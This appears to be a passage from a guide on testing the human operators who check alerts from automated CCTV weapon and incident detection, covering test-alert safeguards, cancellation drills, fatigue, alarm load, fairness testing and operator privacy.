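Staff should first use a picture that contains only the word "test" to check the block that stops test alerts from reaching armed officers. If the block fails during a test that uses a recording of a gunman, officers may run into a station full of passengers. An operator may also mistake a real gun for a test, so operators must treat every alert as real until the console shows that it is a test.

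An organisation that can't guarantee the block should follow AESIA's advice to keep deliberate errors out of live systems, and run its tests on a separate copy of the console. The drawback is that operators will know they are being tested. Neil, Thomas and Baker (2007), in *Threat image projection in CCTV*, wanted tests during normal shifts because people who know about a test probably concentrate harder.

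### Missed events and lost cancellations

Test alerts only cover what happens after the software has detected something. To find out what it misses, somebody has to carry a replica gun past the cameras, at different distances and in different light, while the site is closed and the police know about it. Random checks of unflagged footage would be hopeless for guns, because the detector at the invented station misses one in every 20 million sightings. For more common events such as fights, the organisation can check whether the system raised an alert for each incident that staff, passengers or the police reported, although this will leave out events that nobody noticed.

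Cancellations need a separate drill. The organisation warns everyone in advance, prints "test" across every image, sends an alert to the usual recipients, cancels it and records when each of them acknowledges the cancellation. Some recipients should have the image enlarged on a phone when the cancellation arrives, as the principal at Kenwood did. Even if each of 15 recipients notices 99% of cancellations, and their lapses are independent, about one cancellation in seven will be missed by at least one of them.

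The time from alert to decision should include the wait before anyone opens the alert. An average can hide long delays. If 19 alerts take 20 seconds each and the twentieth takes ten minutes, the average is only 49 seconds. It is better to track the slowest 5% of response times, together with the number of alerts that nobody answered.

### Late shifts and busy hours

A test on a quiet morning is a poor guide to how well the check works in the last hour of a night shift. Attention fades during live monitoring, but evidence from baggage screening suggests that workload matters as much as time. In a four-month field study that Buser describes, screeners read X-ray images for up to an hour at a time, and their hit rate fell over time only when they had many images per minute. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, cites another airport study in which the hit rate began to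 fall after ten minutes of heavy work.

These studies cover minutes, not whole shifts. On shift length, IFSEC Global quotes a British government guide to CCTV control rooms, which warns that 12-hour shifts may bring more fatigue and a higher risk of errors than eight-hour ones.

Tests should cover quiet and busy periods in both early and late hours. Dividing 100 test alerts among these four conditions leaves 25 for each. Even if none of the 25 is missed, the true miss rate could still be 11%, so the organisation will usually have to pool the whole team's results to compare conditions.

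Busy periods are also the most dangerous time to add work. If a lone operator receives 27 alerts an hour and spends two minutes on each, one extra test an hour would raise the average wait from nine minutes to 14. Peak-load tests therefore belong on a second console, where an operator who is not on duty handles a replay of a real busy hour.

### What chemical plants know about alarm load

Process industries have dealt with overloaded control rooms for decades, and their standard reference is EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of industrial equipment users. An often-quoted benchmark from it is an average of no more than about one alarm per operator every ten minutes in normal running. At that rate, a surveillance operator who takes two minutes to check each alert would spend 12 minutes an hour checking, and alerts would wait about 15 seconds on average.

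The consultancy Human Reliability, in *The Psychology Behind Alarm Response*, warns against relying on the average alarm rate. A plant with a comfortable average can still suffer "floods", in which one fault sets off more alarms than anyone can handle. It can also accumulate standing alarms, which remain active and clutter the display after operators have acknowledged them. The same problems can arise in surveillance. A hundred umbrellas opening in a cloudburst outside a station could trigger a flood of alerts within five minutes, and alerts waiting for "another view" could pile up on the screen. As well as its daily total, an organisation should track the number of alerts in its busiest ten minutes and the age of its oldest unresolved alerts.

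The plant benchmark figure applies less well to gun alerts. A plant alarm normally signals a measured change, such as rising pressure, that calls for some action, while at least 99% of the station's gun alerts call for none. One alert every ten minutes would take little of the operator's time, but it would still bring 48 in an eight-hour shift, nearly all of them false, and operators could get used to cancelling them. A site that meets the benchmark still has to test whether its operators recognise the rare real gun.

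### Who appears in the clips

Operators may confirm harmless alerts more often for some groups of people than for others. Live records are a poor way to find out, because people at different stations also carry different things and pass different cameras. The organisation can get a cleaner comparison by filming several actors doing the same thing, such as taking a telephone out of a coat, with the same camera and lighting. It then compares how often operators confirm the alert for each actor. It should also run the clips through the detector separately, since differences could arise at either stage.

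The organisation needs roughly 700 independent decisions for each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false confirmation rates of 10% and 15%. So a test of 50 clips that finds no difference is very weak evidence of fairness.

### Testing the operators or watching them?

A log that records every decision, its speed and its outcome also records an employee's working day in detail, so operators have good reason to fear that a system installed to check the software will be used to assess them. Neil and colleagues, who worked for the Home Office, proposed their CCTV tests explicitly to give management data on operators' performance. At airports, the EU requires extra training for screeners whose scores fall below a threshold, and Buser and colleagues report that some airports reward or penalise staff based on their scores.

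Penalties can also distort the measurement. Airport scores usually count only hits, and on that measure operator B, who confirmed three quarters of the harmless clips, outscores operator A by 97.5% to 85%. Staff who could lose pay over a missed test have an incentive to confirm harmless clips as B did. If managers also measure speed, operators will skip checking the neighbouring camera.

Reporting results only for the whole team removes most of the threat to individual operators and is enough to show whether a new display or a shorter shift helps. But it can hide one person who approves every alert, and that person may be alone on duty when a real alert comes. A workable compromise is to show individual results first to the operator, use them only for training, and wait until each person has seen enough test cases for the score to be reliable. The organisation should agree with staff beforehand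 on who can see the data and when it will delete them, and keep to that agreement even after an incident, when managers will most want to look up an individual's results.
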